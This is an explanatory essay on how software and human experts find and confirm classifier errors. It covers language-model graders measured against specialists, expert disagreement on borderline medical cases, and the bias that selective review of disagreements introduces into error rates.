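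Because the software searches for errors, it can find many similar ones simply because that kind of photograph is common, as in the example of zebras with people. The classifier missed the skis in 26% of the photographs that contained them. Suppose that the test set has 400 photographs of people skiing downhill and that the classifier misses the skis in 26% of those as well. That makes 104 misses, enough to fill five groups of 20. A participant who saw such a group would write "people skiing downhill". The description would fit every photograph in the group, but it would be wrong as an account of where the classifier does worse, since its error rate on these photographs is the same as on skis in general.

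Participants also described the same group differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from PlaneSpot and Domino, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. Johnson and colleagues think this could be useful, because a team could collect several candidate descriptions for each group and test them all.

The participants were all full-time computing students. The researchers chose people with some knowledge of machine learning because most of these tools are meant for developers. Recognising a giraffe takes no special training, so the experiment does not show how radiologists would do with groups of X-rays. They would probably be better at naming what the X-rays had in common, but their training alone would not prevent the skiing mistake. Several participants asked to see more photographs than the 20 provided. A reviewer with access to the whole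 test set can look at more images, as Oakden-Rayner's team did when they labelled the pneumothorax X-rays for drains.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats the output of an automated search as a source of hypotheses. It also presents a separate tool, SemSlicer, designed to collect all the cases that fit a given description, including those the classifier got right.

Later evaluations have often measured something other than whether users' ideas about the classifier were correct. Four machine-learning practitioners compared *HiBug2* with its predecessor, and all preferred it on every criterion. The evaluation of *VISLIX* (2025), a tool that lets users edit the groups the software proposes, relied on interviews with six machine-learning experts who work on driver assistance. Konforti and colleagues measured how much of each of their groups fell inside an already known one.

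### Language models as graders

A reviewer also has to decide whether individual answers are right, and developers increasingly use a language model for this job. Given an answer and a criterion, such as "advises the patient to seek urgent care", the model labels the answer as meeting the criterion or not. Since there are only two labels, kappa and F1 can measure how well the model's grades match a specialist's.

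Specialists disagree with one another, so software is usually judged against their level of agreement, which is easy to calculate unfairly. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a Japanese version of HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with grading criteria. Its two physicians reached a macro-F1 of 0.756 against each other, but scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the adjudicated labels, which their own answers had helped to determine. A model that scored 0.80 against those labels would exceed the physicians' agreement with each other but fall below both of their scores against the labels. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring each of three senior physicians against the other two, with a fourth to settle disagreements.

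Several studies allow a comparison between software and experts. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had lawyers and finance professionals write criteria for answers to 1,100 questions from their work, and tested graders on 101 of them. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports how an open model, Gemma-4-31B, did on 29,511 cases that physicians had graded for the original HealthBench. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compares how a model, a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee graded answers to questions about eye problems. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge research proposals in their field, and tested whether models could tell which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

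| Source | Material | Measure | Experts with one another | Models with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Legal and financial answers | Kappa | 0.589 | 0.535–0.605 |
| *MeditronFO* | Health answers | Macro-F1 | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Health answers, 52 of the original English cases | Macro-F1 | 0.728 | 0.667–0.674 |
| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | Eye answers, accuracy | Kappa | 0.664 | 0.745–0.788 |
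| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | Eye answers, completeness | Kappa | 0.572 | 0.436–0.471 |
| *InsightPro* | Research ideas | Correlation | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Baig and colleagues | AI safety proposals | Share of pairs | 77% | 60% (best model) |

On average, the models often agree with the specialists about as much as the specialists agree with one another. Small differences in either direction mean little. The two rows on HealthBench answers show differences in opposite directions, and the choice of specialists can matter more than the gap between them and the model. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, the same grader had a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another. A model can also beat the baseline just by giving the majority answer, as with the disputed X-rays.

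The last two rows seem to conflict because the tasks were different. The ideas for *InsightPro* came from several systems and probably varied a good deal in quality. The safety proposals all came from one system that had already discarded its weaker ideas, and choosing between two decent proposals is harder. The researchers also found it hard, and their first, unfiltered judgments agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues raised this by letting pairs of researchers discuss their scores, then keeping only proposals on which a researcher felt strongly confident and whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The 77% therefore describes experts on their clearest cases. The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told judges not to focus on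 this. When the researchers hid the question, five models gained an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

Like any aggregate metric, agreement can hide the kind of error that matters most. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* compared how eight clinicians and 11 models sorted 30 written cases into three classes of heart risk. The study used a version of kappa that counts an error of two classes four times as heavily as an error of one. The clinicians' individual kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and their pooled kappa was 0.52, which five of the models matched or exceeded. But several models put a patient two classes away from the right answer, which no clinician did. Someone who saw only the kappas might have thought those five models were interchangeable with an average clinician.

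Models may also be worse at noticing what is missing. In the eye study, the model agreed with the ophthalmologist more than the trainee did on accuracy and empathy, but less on completeness. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found something similar when six open-weight models compared German discharge summaries. The models' chance-corrected agreement with clinicians about which of two summaries was more complete ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.51 among the clinicians. A grader has to know what should be there to judge completeness, just as the radiologist had to know that pneumothorax patients usually have a chest drain to notice that the missed cases had none.

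Pakull and colleagues also asked what would change if a hospital replaced its expert panel with a model, using one of the best-aligned models for each kind of task. The model gave a different rating from the panel in 57.2% of decisions and picked a different winner in 41.7% of comparisons between two summaries. When checking letters to patients for errors, the model missed 10% of those that clinicians considered major or critical, and it raised many false alarms. The models also favoured machine-written text more than the clinicians did. Clinicians preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while the model preferred it in 66.3%.

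A single clinician would also often differ from the panel, so the 57.2% is not as bad as it sounds. In the study's human benchmark, the clinicians' average error on a five-point scale was 0.53 for summaries of medical reports and 0.82 for summaries of nursing notes. Most models matched the clinicians on the nursing notes, but none did on the reports. The study left out commercial models, which European privacy law makes difficult for hospitals to use, and the strongest of those might do better.

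Whether software can take the expert's place largely depends on how precise the question is. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports a kappa of 0.852 between a model and a physician reference when both rated answers to patients' questions about surgery using the same four defined categories. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) covers a looser question, whether the passages extracted to explain a classifier's predictions of European Court of Human Rights outcomes were sufficient. Agreement between the models and a legal expert was at best fair, with kappas between 0.2 and 0.4, and even those figures are unreliable because they come from only 30 documents. The review *Artificial Authority* likewise concludes that models come closest to clinicians when the task concerns observable properties.

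But somebody has to make the question precise. In *PRBench*, qualified professionals wrote all 19,356 criteria, each of which had to test one thing and have a yes-or-no answer. An independent expert then accepted 93.9% of them. A model that applies such criteria saves the specialists a great deal of grading, but it relies on their knowledge of what a good answer contains.

### When the specialists are split

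Models match the majority view less often when specialists disagree about a case. Pakull and colleagues sorted their material by how many clinicians had agreed. The models' accuracy in choosing between two discharge summaries rose sharply from low to medium consensus, then levelled off. Their average error in rating single texts fell only modestly as consensus rose.

A different measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, gave the opposite result for the ratings, with the models furthest from the clinicians where the clinicians were unanimous. It compares the full distribution of the clinicians' ratings with the model's, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. In a simplified example, if every clinician gives a text 5 out of 5 and the model gives it 4, the divergence is 1. If the clinicians split evenly between 3, 4 and 5, the model's 4 has a divergence of only 0.46.

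This is partly built into the measure, because a single answer fits more easily inside a wide spread of answers. But in the chest X-ray study by Elangovan's team, the models' plain accuracy on support devices also trailed the radiologists' by the most on the unanimous cases. Mistakes on clear cases are more worrying than a low score on disputed ones, which may be a poor guide to a model's quality. Pakull and colleagues note that clinicians will trust the model most readily on the clear cases.

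The evidence from safety research is too limited to add much. The best model in *TASTE* chose correctly on 64% of the 63 pairs where other researchers agreed with the label and on 56% of the 16 pairs where they did not. A second model scored 57% and 56%, respectively.

To send only the disputed cases to specialists, a hospital would first have to recognise them. Physicians split on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which ones from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion, and reached an AUC of 0.58. Vectors computed from the full text did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.485. Most cases had only two graders, so some that look unanimous would probably have divided a larger panel, and this makes any prediction look worse. Prediction may be easier for images, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of eye disease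 that reached an AUC of 0.78.

Another option is to run two models and flag the cases on which they differ. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It finds that in safety tests of small language models, the "ambiguous" label that model graders can give is concentrated on hard prompts and on poor or barely intelligible answers. An expert sent only such cases might spend much of their time reading garbled text.

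### Dividing the work

Neither software nor experts do the whole job well, so it makes sense for software to propose groups and for experts to decide which are real and which matter. A radiologist who looked at 20 X-rays from each of the 15 groups that Bissoto's team found would read 300 X-rays instead of 22,281.

The review of Ash, the psychological support chatbot, used roughly this method on single conversations. A language model flagged conversations, and clinicians then checked them. Without the clinicians, the researchers would have counted 264 false alarms from the model as failures of the safety classifier.

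An expert is best placed to decide whether a failure matters, as with degenerative joint disease. But the experiment with the photographs suggests that looking at the group isn't enough to tell whether a pattern is real, however obvious it seems. Someone has to measure recall on new cases, as with the scaphoid fractures.

The arrangement fails when the software proposes nothing. *GH-ESD* acknowledges that statistics may not reveal a failure that is rare in the test data, and predicts that large-scale searches will require closer cooperation between software and people. The k-means test ignored clusters of 100 X-rays or fewer, so it could not have singled out a group as small as the six deformed hips in the hip-fracture audit. Experts should therefore examine some of the errors themselves, preferably before they see the software's groups, which might otherwise determine what they look for.

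Pakull and colleagues think the best current models could serve as a first filter in grading, flagging texts for clinicians to review. If the filter misses 10% of the serious errors, clinicians who read only the flagged texts will miss at least that 10%, and they won't know it unless they also read a random sample of the unflagged texts.

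## How reliable experts are on borderline cases

Dividing the work between software and experts makes sense only if experts can settle the cases they receive. Classifiers will get many of these cases wrong, and experts may find them difficult too. If so, experts' opinions are least reliable on the cases for which a hospital or company most needs them.

### Skin images that defeat networks and doctors

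Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, using magnified photographs of skin lesions from a public collection, each labelled with one of eight diagnoses. They trained five designs of image-recognition network five times each, leaving out a different fifth of the images each time, so that each design could be tested on every image using a network that had not trained on it. All five designs got the same 823 images wrong.

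To find out how many shared errors chance would produce, the researchers kept each network's number of errors but randomly shuffled those errors among the images. In most of the 100,000 shuffles, no more than three images were misclassified by every network. The comparison shows that some images are harder for networks than others, but not why. The networks had learned from overlapping sets of images and might share a fault, so dermatologists provide a more independent check.

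Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnosed 190 of the hard images and 80 controls that every network had classified correctly. They could enlarge the images and see some patient data, but not the labels.

| | Hard images | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Majority diagnosis matched the label | 45 of 152 (29.6%) | 49 of 74 (66.2%) |
| Kappa between majority diagnosis and label | 0.08 | 0.61 |
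| Fleiss' kappa among the doctors | 0.275 | 0.456 |
| Melanomas recognised | 31 of 58 | 9 of 10 |
| Basal cell carcinomas recognised | 0 of 14 | 5 of 8 |

The comparison with the labels covers only images for which a majority of the doctors settled on a definite diagnosis, which excludes 38 hard images and 6 controls. The hard group's larger share of melanomas does not explain the gap. If the doctors had recognised each diagnosis as often in the hard group as among the controls, they would have matched about 70% of the hard images' labels instead of 30%.

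The controls were unusually easy because every network had classified them correctly. The study therefore compares the two extremes, and doctors might do much better on an error that only one network makes.

Cino and colleagues name image quality as a main cause of the failures. The doctors complained about 18 of the 270 images, and most of those 18 were blurred. Even if all 18 were in the hard group, they would make up less than a tenth of it, and the researchers appear to have excluded them from the analysis. Unreported quality problems may have contributed, but blur alone can't explain a fall from 66% to 30%.

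Wrong labels are another possible explanation, especially since images that every network misclassifies are likely to include some. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for only 254 of the hard images, but laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of those labels. Agreement among the doctors also fell, which wrong labels would not explain.

The remaining explanation is that the photographs lack the information needed for a diagnosis. A pathologist can see cells in tissue that no photograph of the surface shows, and a dermatologist in a clinic can touch the lesion and question the patient. Missing information would explain why the doctors agreed less both with the labels and with one another. This is the most plausible of the three explanations, but nobody tested it by letting the doctors examine these patients.

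If asked to correct the test set from the images alone, the six doctors would have overruled 107 of the 152 labels. If most of those labels came from examining tissue, as the traceable ones did, most of the changes would have made the test set worse.

### Biopsies, abstracts and app reviews

Experts also disagree when they look at the tissue itself. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists each diagnose 60 slides from a set of 240. Three leading specialists had already read every slide independently and then agreed on a reference diagnosis for each. The last column of the table shows how often the specialists' first diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis.

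| Panel's diagnosis | The 115 pathologists | The three specialists, before discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

Atypia lies between benign tissue and cancer, so a pathologist can err in either direction. In 35% of readings the pathologists chose a milder diagnosis than the panel, and in 17% a more serious one. Elmore and colleagues point out that the diagnostic categories impose boundaries on tissue that varies continuously. *Factors associated with interobserver variation amongst pathologists*, a 2024 review of biopsies of the womb lining, also found the worst agreement on the category between benign tissue and cancer, where it ranged from 7% to 98% across six studies.

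Models that read text share errors too. In *LR-Robot*, Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models classify research papers on option pricing, a branch of finance, from their abstracts. Experts had labelled 417 of the papers by the asset, the type of option and the modelling approach. When one model got a paper completely wrong, the others usually did too. This happened most often for the modelling approach, where the categories overlap.

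Wei and colleagues conclude that the abstracts were ambiguous, but no expert reread them to check, and there is some evidence against this conclusion. In classifying the type of option, a simple keyword search had a higher average F1 (0.93) than any of the models (0.82 to 0.90), so at least some of the abstracts that a model misclassified must have contained usable clues. When every model fails on a case, the case may be ambiguous, but the models may also share a weakness.

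Binder, Vogt and colleagues (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Automatically Classifying Kano Model Factors in App Reviews*. They classified reviews by whether a feature was a basic need, something users want more of, an unexpected delight or irrelevant. Two researchers labelled 1,622 reviews and a third broke ties. The best classifier was right on 77.5% of the reviews where the first two had agreed and 43.7% of those where they had not. All six classifiers were more accurate on the reviews where the first two had agreed.

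The correlation between the best classifier's errors and the researchers' disagreements was only 0.27. The classifier's overall accuracy of 72.5% implies that the researchers disagreed on about 15% of the reviews, and that about 70% of its errors were on reviews where they agreed. Although the labellers were researchers rather than product managers, and many reviews say little about the context, most of the classifier's errors were on cases that people could judge consistently.

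### Why experts err

Experts are unreliable on borderline cases partly because they can judge the same case differently at different times. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists diagnosed the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, they repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of carcinomas in situ and 53% of atypia cases. So a reviewer who changes a label to or from atypia might well change it back a year later. Showing each reviewer some cases twice would reveal how often this happens.

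Experts may also be consistent but differ in strictness. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three researchers who specialise in how language models work examined "features", which are patterns of activity inside a language model. Each feature came with explanations written by other language models. The experts decided whether the explanations fitted the text passages that activated the feature and, if not, what had gone wrong. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. The experts differed mainly over whether a feature was well explained or "noisy", meaning that it had no coherent pattern to explain.

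How strict experts are can reflect the consequences of a mistake. On the hard skin images, most of the dermatologists called 13 of 26 harmless moles melanoma. Cino and colleagues consider it reasonable to lean towards diagnosing cancer, since missing a melanoma is much more dangerous than a false alarm. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, as with the ovarian tumour model, so it makes cautious doctors look worse than they are.

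Narrow training and limited practice also matter, but less than one might expect. In the breast study, pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week agreed with the panel 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read at least 20. Agreement was 74% for pathologists with no university affiliation and 81% for those whose main job was at an academic medical centre. These differences may partly reflect shared conventions, because the panel members were prominent in research and teaching. Elmore and colleagues found no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses do.

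The reviewer may also anchor on a model's output, using it as the starting point for their own judgement. One of the three experts in the feature study read the software's summary of the explanations before looking at the text passages. For one feature, the summary read "missing". The expert searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanation, then later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same expert reversed two other labels in this way, while the two experts who started with the passages made no such reversals. This observation of three people was not an experiment, but it shows how anchoring can make a reviewer search too literally.

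Anchoring is easy to confuse with difficulty. Cino and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which doctors were less accurate on images that an AI system had misclassified. The six dermatologists also did badly on images that networks had misclassified, even though their task did not involve consulting a network's answer, so the earlier result may reflect hard images rather than anchoring. To measure anchoring, researchers would have to show the same images to some doctors with the model's answer and to others without it.

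Knowing that evaluators have flagged a case as an error could have a similar effect. With only two classes, a radiologist who knows that the classifier's answer of "no fracture" counted as an error can work out that the label is "fracture". The effect on borderline cases could be large, but neither the dermatology study nor the breast study measured it. Cino and colleagues do not report whether their doctors knew that every network had misclassified most of the images. Elmore and colleagues warn that it is unclear how a test set with so many difficult slides affected the pathologists' readings. A simple experiment could measure the effect by giving two groups of doctors the same mixture of images and telling only one group which of them the networks had got wrong.

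### When to trust an expert's judgement

Psychologists have long disagreed about expert intuition, with some studying its errors and others studying professionals who make good decisions under pressure. Kahneman and Klein came from opposite sides of this debate, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting expert intuition. The environment must have stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

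By this standard, a person can be an expert on some cases and not others. A doctor who overlooks a broken hip may soon find out, because the patient still can't walk. A pathologist who diagnoses atypia gets no such feedback. Atypia raises the risk of later cancer, but neither a cancer nor its absence shows whether the diagnosis was right. Decades of practice may therefore make the pathologist more confident but no more accurate.

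Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an intuition is right. The breast study only partly supports them. Pathologists agreed with the panel on 81% of the readings they rated as easier and 62% of those they rated as harder, so they had some sense of their own limits. But they rated 4,829 of the 6,900 readings as easier, and those readings accounted for about 54% of all disagreements with the panel. A hospital that asked for a second opinion only when the first pathologist found the slide hard would miss more than half of these disagreements.

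### What helps, and by how much

The easiest improvement is for each expert to record a judgement before seeing anyone else's. The three breast specialists gave the same diagnosis on 180 of the 240 slides when they worked alone. If they had discussed the slides from the start, nobody would know that they had differed on a quarter of them. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend that software show experts the evidence first and the models' explanations afterwards, although they did not measure how much this improves the labels.

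Written definitions appear to help more. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* compares older studies of borderline breast lesions. In one study, five pathologists were never unanimous. In another, six pathologists first received standard criteria and teaching, and all six agreed on 58% of the cases. The two studies used different slides, so the criteria may not explain all of the difference. The 115 pathologists in the study by Elmore's team had no written definitions, which may have contributed to their low agreement on atypia.

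Definitions can help models too. Wei and colleagues asked eleven language models whether a paper developed or compared a pricing model, then repeated the question with rules for doubtful cases, such as papers that merely apply an existing model. Accuracy rose for all eleven, by 4 to 20 percentage points, and F1 rose for ten. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers' method refines the rules using results on labelled papers.

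A panel helps if its members are more often right than wrong and make their mistakes independently. If three experts are each right with probability p on a question with two answers, then

probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Each expert is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 90% of the time |
| 60% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% |

So voting improves a good panel's answers and makes a bad panel's answers worse. For the hard skin images, adding dermatologists might produce a more stable majority without bringing it any closer to the tissue diagnosis. Voting also can't correct a bias that the panel members share, such as one towards diagnosing melanoma.

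Discussion can help a panel more than voting alone because members can explain what they saw. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues, 2024), 13 specialists from Britain and Ireland judged whether each of ten breast biopsies showed atypia. A local group of pathologists had already failed to agree on these biopsies. The specialists then held two meetings and voted again, and agreement rose from 64.1% to 77.2%.

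The published kappa rises from 0.22 to 0.6, but the two figures seem to come from different formulas. One formula gives a rise from 0.33 to about 0.6, and two closely related ones give a rise from 0.22 to 0.48. Either way, the gain is a little under 0.3, which is large but based on only ten cases. In the individual votes, almost all of the improvement comes from two biopsies on which the specialists became unanimous. The number of voters also fell from 13 to 11 or, for some biopsies, 9, so some dissenters may have left rather than changed their minds.

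The meetings also reversed some decisions. On one biopsy, the specialists first voted 10 to 3 that atypia was present, then 6 to 3 that it was not. In Britain, a woman with this kind of atypia has a further biopsy and, if that finds no cancer, yearly mammograms for five years, whereas a woman without it returns to routine screening. The votes don't show which decision was right, but the discussions did reveal why the specialists disagreed. For instance, some took a loss of the cells' regular orientation as a sign of atypia and others took it as a sign of its absence, a difference that a written definition could settle.

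The feature study seems to show an even larger benefit from using a group of experts. The 16,384 features were far too many to inspect by hand, so each expert spent about two hours labelling a small number, and a classifier learned from those labels and labelled the rest. Kim and colleagues scored the results on 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. The reference labels are another careful opinion, because an author produced them by relabelling these features with help from a language model.

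| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Software's default rules, with no expert | 0.36 |
| Each expert, hand labels and automatic labels together | 0.37–0.41 |
| Each expert, hand labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| Each expert, automatic labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

The combined score is no better than what each expert achieved by hand. The experts had mostly inspected different features, so combining their work replaced many bad automatic labels with hand-made ones, for a net gain of 158 correct labels across the three sessions. Majority voting added only nine, but it had little chance to add more because only 33 features had hand labels from more than one expert. For a company with a few expensive specialists, the result suggests having them label different cases and assigning several people only to the doubtful ones. It also suggests checking automatic labels by hand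 before relying on them.

Experts need more evidence when the material lacks the necessary information. The 115 pathologists saw one slide per patient, whereas in a hospital they could have examined others or ordered special stains. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) used photographs that people had taken of their own skin. Three dermatologists had reviewed each of 716 cases, but all three considered the photographs good enough to assess in only 318. The researchers could separate the three doctors' answers in 78 of those, which were harder than the rest. In these 78 cases, a doctor's first diagnosis matched the leading diagnosis of the other two only 28.6% of the time.

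More information about the patient does not always help, at least with software. Dolphin and Knowles gave three inexpensive AI models the patient's age, symptoms and other details along with the photographs. One model agreed with the dermatologists more on all four measures, another agreed less on all four, and the third had mixed results. Cino and colleagues found that adding age, sex and the location of the lesion did not meaningfully improve their classifiers. Such details change how likely each disease is, but to learn what a blurred photograph hides, a reviewer needs a sharper photograph, an examination of the patient or a tissue sample.

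## Whether a review can yield a trustworthy error rate

Even experts who never made a mistake could arrive at a misleading error rate, because the rate also depends on which cases they read. The plan that takes the least work is selective review, in which experts check only the cases where the classifier and the reference label disagree. Suppose a classifier disagrees with the label on 500 of 10,000 cases, for an accuracy of 95%. Experts read all 500 and decide that the classifier was right in 200 of them. After the developer corrects those 200 labels, accuracy rises to 97%.

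Nobody has read the other 9,500 cases. If the classifier and the label are both wrong on 2% of them, the classifier has made another 190 errors, and its true accuracy is (10,000 − 300 − 190) / 10,000 = 95.1%. The experts corrected only the label mistakes that had counted against the classifier, so those that counted in its favour remain.

The corrected figure can easily be less accurate than the original. Here the original count of 500 errors was 10 too high, and the corrected count of 300 is 190 too low. The correction makes the count less accurate whenever there are more than half as many shared errors as cleared cases. In this example, that means more than 100 shared errors, or about 1% of the matches.

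A classifier is likely to share the test labels' errors when it has learned from labels with the same faults. If annotators always marked fractures in plaster as "no fracture", a classifier trained on their work would do the same, and there would be no mismatch to review. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), a study of software that outlines objects in images, warns that audits that look for disagreement between model and annotation underestimate severe bias once the model has learned the bad annotations.

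### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical laboratories debated this question in the 1990s. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* explains that a new test for an infection may be more sensitive than the old test used to judge it. The new test then detects many infections that the old one missed, and the comparison counts these results as false positives. Laboratories dealt with this through discrepant analysis, in which they ran a further test on the specimens on which the two tests disagreed, reclassified patients accordingly and recalculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity.

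Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that many researchers were using discrepant analysis to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia and overestimating the tests' accuracy. The bias remains even if the further test is perfect. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, calculated the size of the bias and found that it usually makes the new test look better than it is.

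The effect can be dramatic in a small study. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* evaluates a test for two bacteria that infect the lungs. For one of them, the test disagreed with the reference method on three of 58 specimens, which gave a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96%. After the researchers retested the disputed specimens with a third method, both figures became 100%. (Retesting can't be the only change, because the number of specimens positive on the new test also rose, from 12 to 14.)

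The US FDA rejected the practice in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In the guidance's worked example, 220 patients take both a new test and an imperfect comparison test. The last two columns of the table give the patients' true condition, which investigators would not normally know for every patient.

| New test | Comparison test | Patients | Condition present | Condition absent |
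|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A perfect third test on the nine disagreements would agree with the new test in eight, raising the apparent agreement to 219, or 99.5%. The new test is actually right about 212 patients, or 96.4%, so the uncorrected figure was much closer. The error in sensitivity is larger. In the revised table, the new test appears to have caught 45 of 46 patients with the condition (98%), but it actually caught 44 of 51 (86%), because both tests had missed the same six people.

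According to the guidance, even deciding mismatches by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement, because a result can change from disagreement to agreement but never the reverse. For the 10,000 cases, coin flips would clear about 250 mismatches and raise accuracy to 97.5%, higher than the experts achieved with careful work.

Some manufacturers' studies now keep the investigation of disputed specimens separate from the calculation of performance. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports what its investigation found but calculates performance from the original results.

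Evaluations of medical AI still use the old method. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) compared software with radiologists' reports on CT scans of 3,316 patients who might have blood clots in the lungs. Doctors reviewed only the 95 scans on which the two disagreed. By the resulting standard, the software missed 23 of 717 patients with clots (sensitivity 96.8%) and the radiologists missed 60 (91.6%).

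The researchers acknowledge that they did not recheck the scans on which the software and the radiologists agreed, but argue that shared mistakes would not have affected the comparison. They are right that shared misses would not change which did better, because each would add one miss to both counts. The rates are less certain. If 1% of the 2,588 scans that both called negative contained a clot, the sensitivities would be 93.4% and 88.4%, and the radiologists would have missed 1.8 times as many clots as the software instead of 2.6 times. Some shared misses are likely, since all 23 of the software's known misses and 58 of the radiologists' 60 were in the smaller branches of the arteries.

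Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, followed a similar plan with 848 sets of stomach biopsies in Wales. Where the software and the original pathologist agreed, their diagnosis became the reference. Where they differed, at least two experts who could see the earlier diagnoses discussed the case. The software found all 40 cancers, a sensitivity of 100%, but a cancer that both it and the pathologist had missed would have counted as a correct negative. The review was still worth doing for the patients, because it found eight lesions that the pathologists had missed, including a cancer that one had signed off as a benign ulcer.

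### What happened when experts rechecked ImageNet

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail a selective review in image recognition. A panel of five examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large classifier had made on a part of ImageNet in which a photograph can have several correct labels. The panel saw the classifier's answer and the existing labels, discussed the pictures they disagreed on, and looked things up. In one picture, the classifier had called a yellow car a taxi, although only its colour suggested this. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city, and found photographs of matching taxis there.

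The panel cleared 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes because the classifier's answer was right, the case was unclear or the label was wrong. It judged that 41% of the remaining 378 would be obvious mistakes to anyone who understood the class definitions, such as calling a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

The review is valuable as an account of what the classifier gets wrong. The researchers turned 68 of the obvious mistakes, each made by at least three of four strong models, into a small test set for later models. The new accuracy figure is harder to trust. Vasudevan and colleagues state that if every model they evaluated gave the same wrong answer for a picture, and that answer matched a wrong label, they never reviewed the picture. Earlier panels had already checked many models' predictions on these pictures, so they had probably found many of the bad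 labels. But the percentages imply a test set of about 18,000 pictures, and if only 1.7% of the apparent successes were wrong, they would offset all 298 apparent mistakes that the review cleared.

Selective review can also distort comparisons. On 1,000 of the pictures, the classifier scored 97.8% and the best human labeller 97.4%, a difference of about four pictures. An earlier panel had assessed the human's answers once, but only the models' mistakes were reviewed again. A newer model, Greedy Soups, first scored 98.1% on the corrected labels. The later panel then reviewed 198 of its answers that nobody had assessed before and accepted 92 of them, which raised its score to 98.6%. A model whose mistakes nobody has reviewed would be at a disadvantage of roughly half a percentage point.

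*RePOPE* (2025) reports the effect of relabeling a whole test, including the questions that models appeared to get right. The test asks models whether a particular object is in a picture. With the new labels, the number of correct "yes" answers fell considerably. On one of the three sets of questions, the number of wrong "yes" answers nearly doubled for most models, so faulty labels had been hiding about half of them. On another set, that number fell.

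### Reviewing some of the matches

Relabelling everything is rarely practical, but relabelling a random sample of the agreements is enough to remove the bias. The FDA describes a design in which investigators apply the reference standard to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Reviewers don't need to check every disagreement either. In a second test set with more than 900 unreviewed disagreements, Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 100 and judged that 47 were not classifier errors, close to the 44% they had found in their full review of the first set.

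For the 10,000 cases, suppose experts read 100 random mismatches and 300 random matches.

| | Cases | Reviewed | Classifier wrong | Estimated errors in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches | 500 | 100 | 60 | 300 |
| Matches | 9,500 | 300 | 6 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 66 | 490 |

Each group counts in proportion to its size:

error rate = 0.05 × 60/100 + 0.95 × 6/300 = 0.030 + 0.019 = 0.049

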